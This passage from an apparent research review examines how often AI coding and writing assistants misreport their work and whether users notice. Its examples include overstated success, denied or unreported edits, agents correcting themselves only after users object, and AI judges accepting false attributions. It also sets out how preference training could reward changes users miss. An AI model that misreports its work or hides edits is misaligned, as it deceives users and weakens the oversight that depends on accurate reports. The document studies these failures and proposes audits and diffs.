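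Of the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The accuracy figures for an automatic detector they also built imply that a smaller share of individual claims, about one in five, was unfaithful. Some of these unfaithful claims may have been true, because a claim counts as unfaithful if the agent had no good grounds for it.

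To find out what kinds of claims these were, the researchers used a separate set of 339. Each came from a case in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem.

| Type of unfaithful claim | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending the finished work to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 items on a to-do list that has ten |
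| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess about a fault as its established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent says a live website is running a fix when it is still running the old version |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two types.)

Most of these claims are about whether the work succeeded. If an agent says a fix works and it doesn't, the user will probably find out when the program fails. A false statement about what the agent did, such as "I changed only the formatting," can go unnoticed because a report can go out with a rewritten paragraph without anything visibly breaking.

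The study's closest category is misreported action history, a type of "misreported observations" that accounted for 13 of the claims (3.8%). Not all of these were denials. For example, Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip to a button when it had not.

Another of their cases is closer to an assistant substituting its own work and denying it. A user wanted a card in an app to show why something had failed. The agent instead edited a list on the settings page, then falsely reported that the message would appear on the card.

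We can't treat the 37.24% as the rate at which agents deny making changes. We also can't estimate that rate by taking 3.8% of the 37.24%, because the 3.8% comes from claims that users challenged, and users are more likely to challenge a claim about code that visibly fails than one about an edit they never saw.

When users did challenge a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of three turns and 5.57 minutes. This work often included repairing the code as well as correcting the report. The recorded time excludes the time users spent reading and typing between the agent's replies. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

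### Descriptions of proposed code changes

Two studies of pull requests found more favourable results. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, with a written description that reviewers read before accepting or rejecting the change. When an agent writes the description, it is a change report that reviewers can compare with the diff.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 accepted pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They measured how similar each description was to its code, in both vocabulary and meaning. The agents' descriptions matched the code as well as people's did, or slightly better. On one measure of meaning, the average similarity was 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people.

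The comparison is useful because people also describe their own changes badly. But the method measures whether a description and the code are about the same thing, not whether the description is true. "I did not change the login page" would probably score well against code that changes the login page. The study also covers only accepted pull requests, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected because the description was wrong.

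Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used a formula to look for mismatches between description and code in 23,247 pull requests by agents. The formula checks, for instance, whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. It flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%). In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. If those figures hold for all 23,247, the true rate is about 2.4%.

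This figure is far below 37.24%, but the two studies count different things. A diff shows which lines changed, so it can expose a description that lists changes the agent never made. It can't show whether a fix works, and most of the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues classified were about success. Yang and colleagues also counted any report with at least one unfaithful claim, while Gong and colleagues counted only clear mismatches. The lower figure is more relevant to whether assistants misstate what they changed, though such a simple formula would miss one undisclosed edit in a long, otherwise accurate description.

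Gong and colleagues also classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. In 45.4% of these, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, which is the closest match to an assistant replacing a user's work without saying so. Agents therefore seem to exaggerate their work more often than they understate it.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which produced more than half of the mismatches. Reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those, but they may have rejected some because the work was unfinished, not because they noticed a false description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and labels that mark work in progress. For the other four agents, the acceptance rate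 works out at about 62% with a clear mismatch and 82% without. Reviewers therefore accepted most of these agents' mismatched pull requests, either because they missed the problem or because they wanted the code anyway.

### What complaints leave out

The 339 claims come from a larger study of disagreements between developers and agents, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

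The agent had misreported its work in 22.58% of the episodes that users complained about. In 10.20%, it had gone beyond the request, for example by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that involved misreporting grew. When the researchers analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, they found no statistically significant growth in either. The overall growth may therefore partly reflect a shift towards command-line tools, where misreporting makes up more of the complaints.

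The agent corrected itself without prompting in 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. In 91%, it made the correction only after the developer objected.

A count based on objections leaves out everything that developers missed and anything they noticed and fixed themselves. Yang and colleagues also included a case among the 339 claims only if the agent admitted the problem. A case in which an agent changed something and kept denying it would be missing from their set, even if the user had objected repeatedly.

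It seems likely that developers let many unfaithful claims pass without comment. Tang and colleagues, who relied on developers' complaints, found about 18 episodes of misreporting per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues checked one report per session against the records and found that 37 in 100 contained an unfaithful claim, and a session can include several reports. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and some of the unchallenged claims were probably too minor to bother with.

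Shyness is unlikely to explain much of this silence. Baumann and colleagues found that developers pushed back on or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. Developers also threw away about 30% of agent-written code, but the data don't show how often they did so because something looked wrong.

These developers also differ from someone who asks an assistant to format a report. They chose to publish their logs, which suggests an unusual interest in how agents work. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote almost all the code the developer kept, so developers were often checking the agent's work rather than looking for changes to their own.

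### How much a suspicion is worth

The careful reader from the first section caught 80% of altered paragraphs and wrongly flagged about 7% of unaltered ones. If *p* is the share of paragraphs that the assistant altered, the share of this reader's suspicions that are correct is:

0.80 × p ÷ [0.80 × p + 0.067 × (1 − p)]

| Paragraphs altered | Suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% |
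| 30% | 84% |

None of the studies gives *p* for a user's own report, but they suggest when it is likely to be higher. A user has more reason to suspect an unfamiliar line if the assistant reorganised a long document or was asked to fix problems as well as to format, and less reason if the task was a small edit to Python code.

An assurance from the assistant should change this estimate only if the assistant is less likely to give one when it has altered the user's work. If an assistant ends every job with "I changed only the formatting", the user can't learn from that statement whether it is true.

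### Error and intent

Most of these results look like mistakes. Changing an amount in a charity's accounts, as a model did in DELEGATE-52, served no obvious purpose, and a grammar revision that left an argument contradicting itself would do little to promote self-driving cars.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for working code and for responses that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. This could explain why agents exaggerate their work more often than they understate it, even if their false reports are honest mistakes.

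Session records can show whether an agent's statement matches what it did, and sometimes that the agent had the correct information. In the to-do list case, a directory listing showed six old items and four new ones, yet the agent reported 14. Another agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only a summary line of the output and reported "All clean". That line can appear even when there are errors, and a later check found an error. The agent may have cut the output to conceal errors, but cutting long output down to a summary is also a common way to save space.

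SWE-chat includes the reasoning that agents wrote before acting in more than 6,600 sessions. If an agent wrote that it planned to hide an edit, that would be strong evidence of intent. The absence of such a passage would be only weak evidence against intent, because an agent's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its behaviour.

An experiment could test better than old records can whether agents omit edits from their reports only because they lose track of them. Researchers would give agents the same editing tasks under two rules, one that permits rewording and one that forbids it, and compare each report with the diff. Agents that lose track of their edits should fail to report rewording about equally often under both rules. If agents left it out more often when it was forbidden, forgetfulness alone could not explain the omissions.

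## What is lost when oversight relies on users checking

Most people never compare an assistant's report with a record of what it did. Developers have the tools to do this, but in a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions. (This is not the Wu who ran the experiment with swapped AI responses.) Oversight therefore depends heavily on users. They approve work before it goes out, and AI companies learn from their complaints and ratings how an assistant is doing and train assistants partly on which responses people prefer.

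### Approval before use

Suppose a reviewer catches a share *d* of the substitutions in a document and misses the rest, 1 − *d*. If *k* people review the document independently, a substitution gets through only when all of them miss it, which has probability (1 − *d*)^*k*.

The table uses detection rates from two earlier experiments. Wu's annotators caught 9% of swaps, and people who had watched the film of a kidnapping corrected 61% of altered answers. Both rates are only illustrations, because nobody in those experiments was checking their own document.

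| Independent reviews | Substitutions that get through if d = 0.09 | Substitutions that get through if d = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 39% |
| 2 | 83% | 15% |
| 3 | 75% | 6% |
| 10 | 39% | under 0.01% |

If each reviewer notices 9% of substitutions, ten reviewers together miss as many as one reviewer who notices 61%. Reducing the share missed to below 5% would take 32 reviewers at the 9% rate or four at the 61% rate.

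Real reviewers would do worse than this, because they tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of the substitutions change a fact, and each reviewer catches 95% of those. The other half change only the emphasis of an argument, and each reviewer catches 27%. Each reviewer still catches 61% on average, but three reviewers together now miss 19% of the substitutions instead of 6%, and nearly all of those are changes of emphasis.

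Reviewers may also have the same reasons for not looking. If an assistant says it changed only the formatting, for example, they may all skip checking the wording. A colleague who reviews the document later has usually never seen the original, and may assume that the author has already checked the edited version. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a similar limit in code review, where reviewers must judge what they can see without fully knowing how a person and an AI produced it.

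Running the same AI reviewer several times may add very little. In one test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. All five AI reviews missed the error, objected instead to an assumption about sorting, and declared the code correct. If five reviewers were independent and each had a 61% detection rate, they would all miss a bug less than 1% of the time.

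#### Physicians checking AI drafts

Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe a simulation that their team published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from patients and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
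- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot
- a reply that overlooked diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in a child

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each one. Only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% left each error in, at least one in five must have edited the draft and still missed the error. A user's edits to a document are therefore weak evidence that they checked all of it.

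This study did not test substitution, because the physicians had no original of their own to compare with the draft and needed medical knowledge to spot the errors. With 20 people and four errors, the exact rate is also uncertain. But reviewing the drafts was their whole task, and some of the errors could have seriously harmed a patient.

One explanation Biro and Ratwani suggest is that people monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, which may have made the physicians less alert. An assistant that rarely substitutes its own work could likewise make both a user and a second reviewer less alert, which is another reason not to treat reviewers as independent.

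In another study by the same team, two pairs of people read out 11 scripts of real consultations while two AI note-takers wrote them up. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, most commonly omissions. Missing text can be harder to spot than wrong text. If an assistant drops a qualification while formatting a report, the user sees no odd sentence that would prompt them to check.

#### Whether the review takes place

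Research on AI note-taking mostly measures time saved and workload. *From authoring to editing* argues that this research doesn't establish whether clinicians review the notes at all, or whether they are good at it. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, how much they check. The 56 who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less.

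The overall detection rate is the share of documents that someone checks multiplied by the share of substitutions they catch when checking. Someone who checks 70% of documents and catches 61% of the substitutions in them has an overall rate of about 43%. Even if they caught every substitution in the documents they checked, their overall rate would be only 70%. People may overstate how much they check, so the real maximum could be lower.

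Developers are more used to reviewing other people's work. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, while 56% said they inspected diffs. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

Agents often ask permission to do things like run commands or open sensitive files. Even among careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, which was not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so developers may check least closely when agents do the most.

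In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They found no recorded review for 61%, and in many of the others the only reviewer was another AI. A person took part in the recorded review of 16%.

That is a minimum, because a developer who reads a change and accepts it without comment leaves no record of having reviewed it. It also doesn't show that people neglect AI code in particular. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. However, about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests.

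A recorded review can also be very brief. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) looked at changes that AI made to build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program, and found that reviewers often accepted them with just "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote something seems to attract their attention. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved across the code in much the same way, which suggests that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether reviewers found them, so the extra time may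 not have improved detection. When an assistant denies rewriting a paragraph, the user doesn't get this prompt to look longer.

### Complaints and ratings as a measure of safety

A company can't count the substitutions that nobody reports. If it compares assistants by their complaints, it may rank them backwards, as in this invented example:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a substitution | 2% | 8% |
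| Share of substitutions that users catch and report | 60% | 10% |
| Tasks with a reported substitution | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Tasks with an unreported substitution | 0.8% | 7.2% |

Assistant B gets a third fewer complaints than Assistant A, but it substitutes its own work for the user's four times as often and leaves nine times as many substitutions unreported. It gets fewer complaints because users are only one-sixth as likely to notice each substitution, which more than offsets the larger number of substitutions.

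In the experiments with witness statements, people noticed some alterations several times as often as others. Detection rates could differ this much between assistants A and B if A tended to get figures wrong while B reworded arguments and denied it.

Mistaken complaints would make the comparison even less clear. If users also complained about 1% of the tasks in which the assistant had substituted nothing, more than half of the complaints about assistant B would be unfounded. A company that investigated a few of them might conclude that its users were imagining the substitutions.

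Trends in complaints are just as hard to interpret. Complaints would fall if an assistant stopped rewriting people's work, but also if it denied the rewriting more convincingly. They could rise if it began to admit its changes. The fall in complaints that Tang and colleagues found among users of coding agents could therefore mean that agents improved, that users noticed less, or both.

Ratings are also a weak check, because users may be happier with a result when the AI has rewritten their work without their noticing. People can also rate an assistant highly while missing its mistakes. In the physician simulation, 90% of participants said they trusted the AI's drafts and 75% considered them safe to use, although they had missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

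### Preferences as training data

To train an assistant on human preferences, a company first collects preference labels, which record which of two responses a person thought was better. It uses these to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score, *r*. The usual formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer response A to response B:

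P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The company then trains the assistant to produce responses that get high scores from the reward model, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

#### Training on swapped labels

Wu tested how wrong labels affect this process by training reward models of two sizes on 160,800 pairs of responses, with some of the labels swapped at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong in the smaller model's training data and 32.6% in the larger model's. Accuracy, which is how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%.

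The formula helps explain this. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If someone swaps a fifth of the labels, A wins only 74% of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap shrinks by more than half, to about 1.05. A still has the higher score, so a test of accuracy would not detect the change.

The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the clearest differences left it mostly intact. People are probably also least likely to notice a swap when the choice was close.

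To see how swapped labels affect an assistant's output, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random. But the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew, so anyone looking only at those scores would have thought it was working. This was a simplified test with small reward models, and Wu did not train an assistant on them.

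#### Missed swaps are not wrong labels

These results don't show that real preference labels are wrong at these rates. In Wu's experiment with people, the software swapped the annotators' choices on purpose, whereas an ordinary platform would have saved them unchanged. The annotators missed 91% of the swaps. If they were the only check, that share of errors would remain, so 18% of labels would have to be swapped for 16.3% to stay wrong.

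Errors on that scale can occur. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated responses. Correcting the bug changed which response the ratings favoured in nearly half of the examples. It was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. But this is one case, and the cause was software rather than people forgetting what they had preferred.

#### Replacing people with AI judges

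AI companies can also use AI models as judges in place of human annotators. Wu asked 15 models to choose one response from each pair and give reasons, then congratulated them on choosing the other response and asked them to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In one example, a model argued against its own earlier reasons.

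The models had an advantage over people because their first answer was still in the conversation, where they could look it up. That makes them more like a user who has the original document open. Some seem to have relied on the reasons they had written to spot the mismatch. When Wu had the models give only a choice at first, the share of false statements that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly all of the false statements.

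Wu also told the models which response they had really chosen, said the other was much better, and suggested they reconsider. Of the 13 models with clean results, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Giving way to pressure isn't the same as failing to notice a swap, but the final label is no more reliable than if they had missed a swap. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

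### Whether training favours changes that users miss

Training could also encourage substitution when every label is correct. Suppose an unnoticed rewrite raises a user's rating by *g*, because the text reads better, while a noticed one lowers it by *c*. The average effect on the rating is:

(1 − d) × g − d × c

Rewriting users' work benefits the AI on average when d is less than g ÷ (g + c), where d is the share of rewrites that users catch, g is the gain from an unnoticed rewrite, and c is the loss from getting caught. If c is four times g, the threshold is 20%, so the AI would benefit on average at a detection rate of 9% but not at 61%.

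Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so an assistant could learn to rewrite people's work without anyone wanting it to. It could also learn to deny the changes if denials make users less likely to notice them. The argument depends on people liking the rewrites, which is plausible because the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues usually preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. It would fail if the people rating the responses could see every change, or if the company separately penalised changes nobody had asked for.

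Researchers often cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that training on approval has this kind of effect. The team trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After the training, people approved between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more correct. On one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

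The experiment now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the training code cut passages so short that the model often could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the full passage either, so it could reward plausible answers without being able to check them against the full text. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

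The tests with people were not repeated, and the programming task was not rerun. The original result still shows only that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate if its reward doesn't depend on the facts. People with three minutes to check a long passage may reward answers in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some further support. After a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. But four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a marketplace test: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

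Neither experiment involved changes to a user's own work. Training on approval could still plausibly make assistants rewrite more and admit it less, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

### What users are good at catching

Users still know better than anyone what they asked for. An outside reviewer can see that an assistant shortened a paragraph, but may not know whether the user wanted it shorter. Users do object when they notice that an assistant has overstepped. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of the developers said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they requested, and 65% because it had misunderstood the task.

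Human review can also remove many errors. *For the record*, which surveys research on AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians used AI drafts to write discharge notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received, and all but the least experienced physician removed them. That is only one error, and an invented treatment is much easier to recognise than a change of emphasis.

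Large errors also tend to surface when people use the work. A program crashes, a total doesn't add up, or a client asks about a missing section. A rewritten argument is less likely to be noticed this way, and some errors surface too late, as could have happened with the child with diabetic ketoacidosis.

Companies can estimate what users miss by having experts audit a random sample of tasks. The audit can be fairly small. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI note-taker for 7,545 notes over two months. Physicians rated 356 of the notes for omissions, invented content and other errors, and judged how much harm each error could have done.

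An audit of that size would be enough to correct the ranking of assistants A and B. With 356 randomly chosen tasks for each, the estimated substitution rate would usually fall between about 0.5% and 3.5% for A, and between about 5% and 11% for B. The company could then estimate each assistant's detection rate by dividing the share of tasks in which users reported a substitution by the share in which the audit found one.

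For this to work, the auditors would need the user's request, the original and the returned version, which some users will not want to share. They would also need a way to find changes other than checking by eye, or they would miss some of the same substitutions that users miss.

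## Whether showing a diff makes people notice

A diff shows which words changed, but the user still has to look at it and work out how each change affects the meaning.

### How a program computes a diff

Most diff programs look for the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. The program marks the remaining words as deleted if they are in the original and inserted if they are in the new version.

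Suppose a user writes "This plan may not work in winter" and the assistant returns "This plan may work in winter". Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the original and the first j words of the new version. It is 0 when i or j is 0. The program fills in the other values one at a time:

- If word i of the original is the same as word j of the new version, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
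- If the two words differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

| | This | plan | may | work | in | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **plan** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **may** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **not** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **work** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **in** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **winter** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

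The bottom right corner shows that the two versions share six words in order. To find out which six, the program works backwards from that corner. It moves diagonally whenever the two words match, which pairs up "winter", "in" and "work". The next word of the original, "not", has no match, so the program marks it as deleted and moves up a row. It then pairs up "may", "plan" and "This". The diff shows only the deletion of "not", which turned a warning into encouragement.

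Now suppose the assistant returns "The scheme could fail during winter", which shares only the word "winter" with the original. The diff marks six words as deleted and five as inserted, although the two sentences mean much the same.

The size of a diff therefore doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revision, contrasts this kind of word matching with methods that align whole phrases by meaning. Those methods could show that "could fail" has replaced "may not work", but unlike the longest common subsequence, they depend on a judgment about what the phrases mean, which can be wrong.

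Moving text also makes a diff longer. If an assistant moves a paragraph to another page, a simple diff shows the whole paragraph as deleted in one place and inserted in the other, even if no words changed. A small change inside the moved paragraph would then be hard to see.

For some jobs, though, the size of the diff is very informative. If a user asks only for formatting, a program can strip the formatting from both versions and compare the words. An empty diff takes no effort to read and confirms the assistant's statement that it changed only the formatting, while any difference shows that the statement is false. If the user also asked for spelling corrections, the diff will contain many small changes. A rewritten paragraph will still stand out as a solid block of marked text, but a deleted "not" will be easy to miss among the corrections.

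### What a diff leaves to the user

Of the five steps to noticing a substitution, a diff spares users from remembering the original and comparing the versions themselves. They also don't have to decide whether to doubt the assistant or their own memory, because both sentences are on the screen.

Showing a diff works only if software computes it from a copy saved before the assistant started. A list that the assistant writes is still a change report, even if it is laid out like a diff. The saved copy also has to be somewhere the assistant can't edit it, or the software may compare the assistant's version with itself.

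Users can be shown a diff and still miss a change. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* argues that users have to notice an AI's choice before anything else in the interface can help them with it. Designers often provide buttons for undoing or correcting what an AI did, but these are useless to someone who hasn't noticed that there is anything to undo. Even a choice shown on the screen can go unnoticed, as in a well-known experiment the paper cites, where people watching students pass a ball fail to see a man in a gorilla suit walk among them. A user checking whether the headings look right could similarly miss a red line through "not".

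The paper describes two further problems that apply to diffs. People may see that something has changed without understanding how, especially if they would have to remember the earlier version to compare. A diff solves this for a single word, but works less well for a page of alternating red and green text. People may also know the choices are there and decide to ignore them, as most do with updated terms and conditions.

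The paper argues that having an AI point out its own doubtful choices leaves users exposed to the same errors, because the AI can be confidently wrong about its mistakes too. It favors designs that keep the original in view. In one, a language model greys out the less important words of a document instead of writing a summary, so readers can skim the dark text but still see the greyed-out words. In user studies, people answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately with this display than with ordinary text. The paper notes that showing more context usually requires some effort from users, and that they may abandon a tool that takes too much effort.

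### Experiments with marked edits

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an early attempt at an editor that shows people an AI's edits one by one. In the paper's survey of 64 professionals, 17% of respondents said they sometimes copied a chatbot's new version of a document in full. InkSync requires the model (GPT-4 in these experiments) to list each edit as a piece of the user's text and its replacement, rather than return a new version. The software discards any edit whose "original" text isn't in the document, marks the others in red and green, and changes nothing until the user accepts an edit.

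This design prevents unmarked substitutions because the model can change text only through the list. But people can still accept bad edits. The researchers had 35 people customise travel agency emails, and instructed the model to put subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. When the edits were marked but carried no warnings, people kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate ones. When InkSync also warned them that an edit contained new, unverified information and offered search queries for checking it, they kept out 43.5%. When another participant then audited the finished email with the AI's text highlighted, the two stages together stopped or caught 73%.

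These rates measure what the warnings and the audit added to a display of edits. They don't measure the effect of the display itself, because people saw the marked edits in both conditions. People could see that the AI had inserted a sentence about Madagascar, but not that the sentence was false. A user looking for substitutions in their own report has an easier job, because any rewriting they didn't ask for counts, whether or not it is accurate. So 23.4% is not the detection rate to expect from a diff. The percentages also leave out how many accurate edits people turned down, so some of the improvement may reflect general caution.

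An earlier experiment with InkSync came closer to testing the display. Some people revised emails with a chatbot that put its edits in the document, while others had to work a chatbot's plain replies into the text themselves. The first group edited faster and left slightly fewer errors of grammar and tone, but the difference in errors was not statistically significant. The experiment also measured the quality of the emails, not whether people noticed each change.

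InkSync's warning would be a weak defence against substitution. It appears when an edit adds information, so it would not appear if the model deleted "not" from a sentence. The warning also relies on the model to flag its own edits. The model's flags agreed with a human check in 97.5% of 200 cases, but a model that misreports its edits might also fail to flag them.

Other kinds of marking can make people less careful. *HoT* (2025) tested having a model highlight the key facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Those who saw the highlights caught 54.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2% for those who saw plain answers. They were also about 15 seconds faster and rejected fewer correct answers (15.5% against 21.2%).

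On these averages, d-prime was about 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without, so people with highlights were a little worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were also much more willing to accept whatever answer they saw. Highlights that a model chooses can make an answer look well supported even when it isn't. A diff only marks what changed, so it doesn't give the same impression, but a reassuring label such as "12 improvements" might.

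Marking likely errors doesn't reliably help professionals either. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 42 professional editors machine translations with four kinds of highlighting. The highlights' usefulness depended on the subject matter, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people had only modestly different effects from automatic ones, so more accurate highlighting may not be enough.

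People also have to understand the markings. *PeerPen* is a tool that suggests changes to messages people write online to support others with mental health problems. It shows the old text struck through in red and the replacement in green. According to *PeerPen* (2026), some users couldn't immediately tell which part of a longer message a suggestion referred to, and one didn't understand what the colours meant. Four users suggested highlighting the affected passage in the draft itself. Many people who ask an assistant to format a report have never seen a diff, unlike developers, who read them every day.

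Users who like having a diff may still not read it carefully. *TreeWriter* (2026) tested an editor for long documents that highlights an AI's changes and asks for confirmation before applying them. Participants valued these features, but many said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely.

None of these experiments measured how often people notice the same substitutions with and without a diff. The experiment on denied rewrites proposed earlier could do so by adding a group that sees a diff of the original and the returned document. Some of the documents should have dozens of requested corrections, because a single unrequested change is hardest to spot among many requested ones.

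### Reading diffs every day

GitHub shows reviewers a diff for every pull request, so its records give some idea of what happens when people read diffs routinely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents and who made 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

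When reviews are ordered by the reviewer's experience, approvals rose further, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. The code did not get shorter over the period. People also did not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

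Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to the agents and inspecting their work less. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during 2025. If the code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests growing queues but doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

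A second study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a change in reviewers' behaviour but no decline in the language of their comments. Approval rose steadily. These results could mean that reviewers examined fewer changes but took as much care as before over each one, or that the code improved.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer said that reviews now arrive so quickly that "things are getting pushed that aren't ready". Others reported fatigue.

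Software could reduce that load without judging what a change means. It could hide corrections that alter only a letter or two and list changes to numbers, names and words such as "not", "may" and "must" first. These rules would miss a subtle change of emphasis, but they would catch the missing "not" in the winter plan. The software would also have to keep every hidden change one click away, because otherwise users could again miss changes to their work.

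### Asking the assistant what it changed

A change report is much easier to read than a diff. A user can read "I shortened paragraph four and removed the second example" in a few seconds, but might need a minute to work out the same changes from the markings. A report can also give a reason for the change. But the coding agents described earlier often misreported their work.

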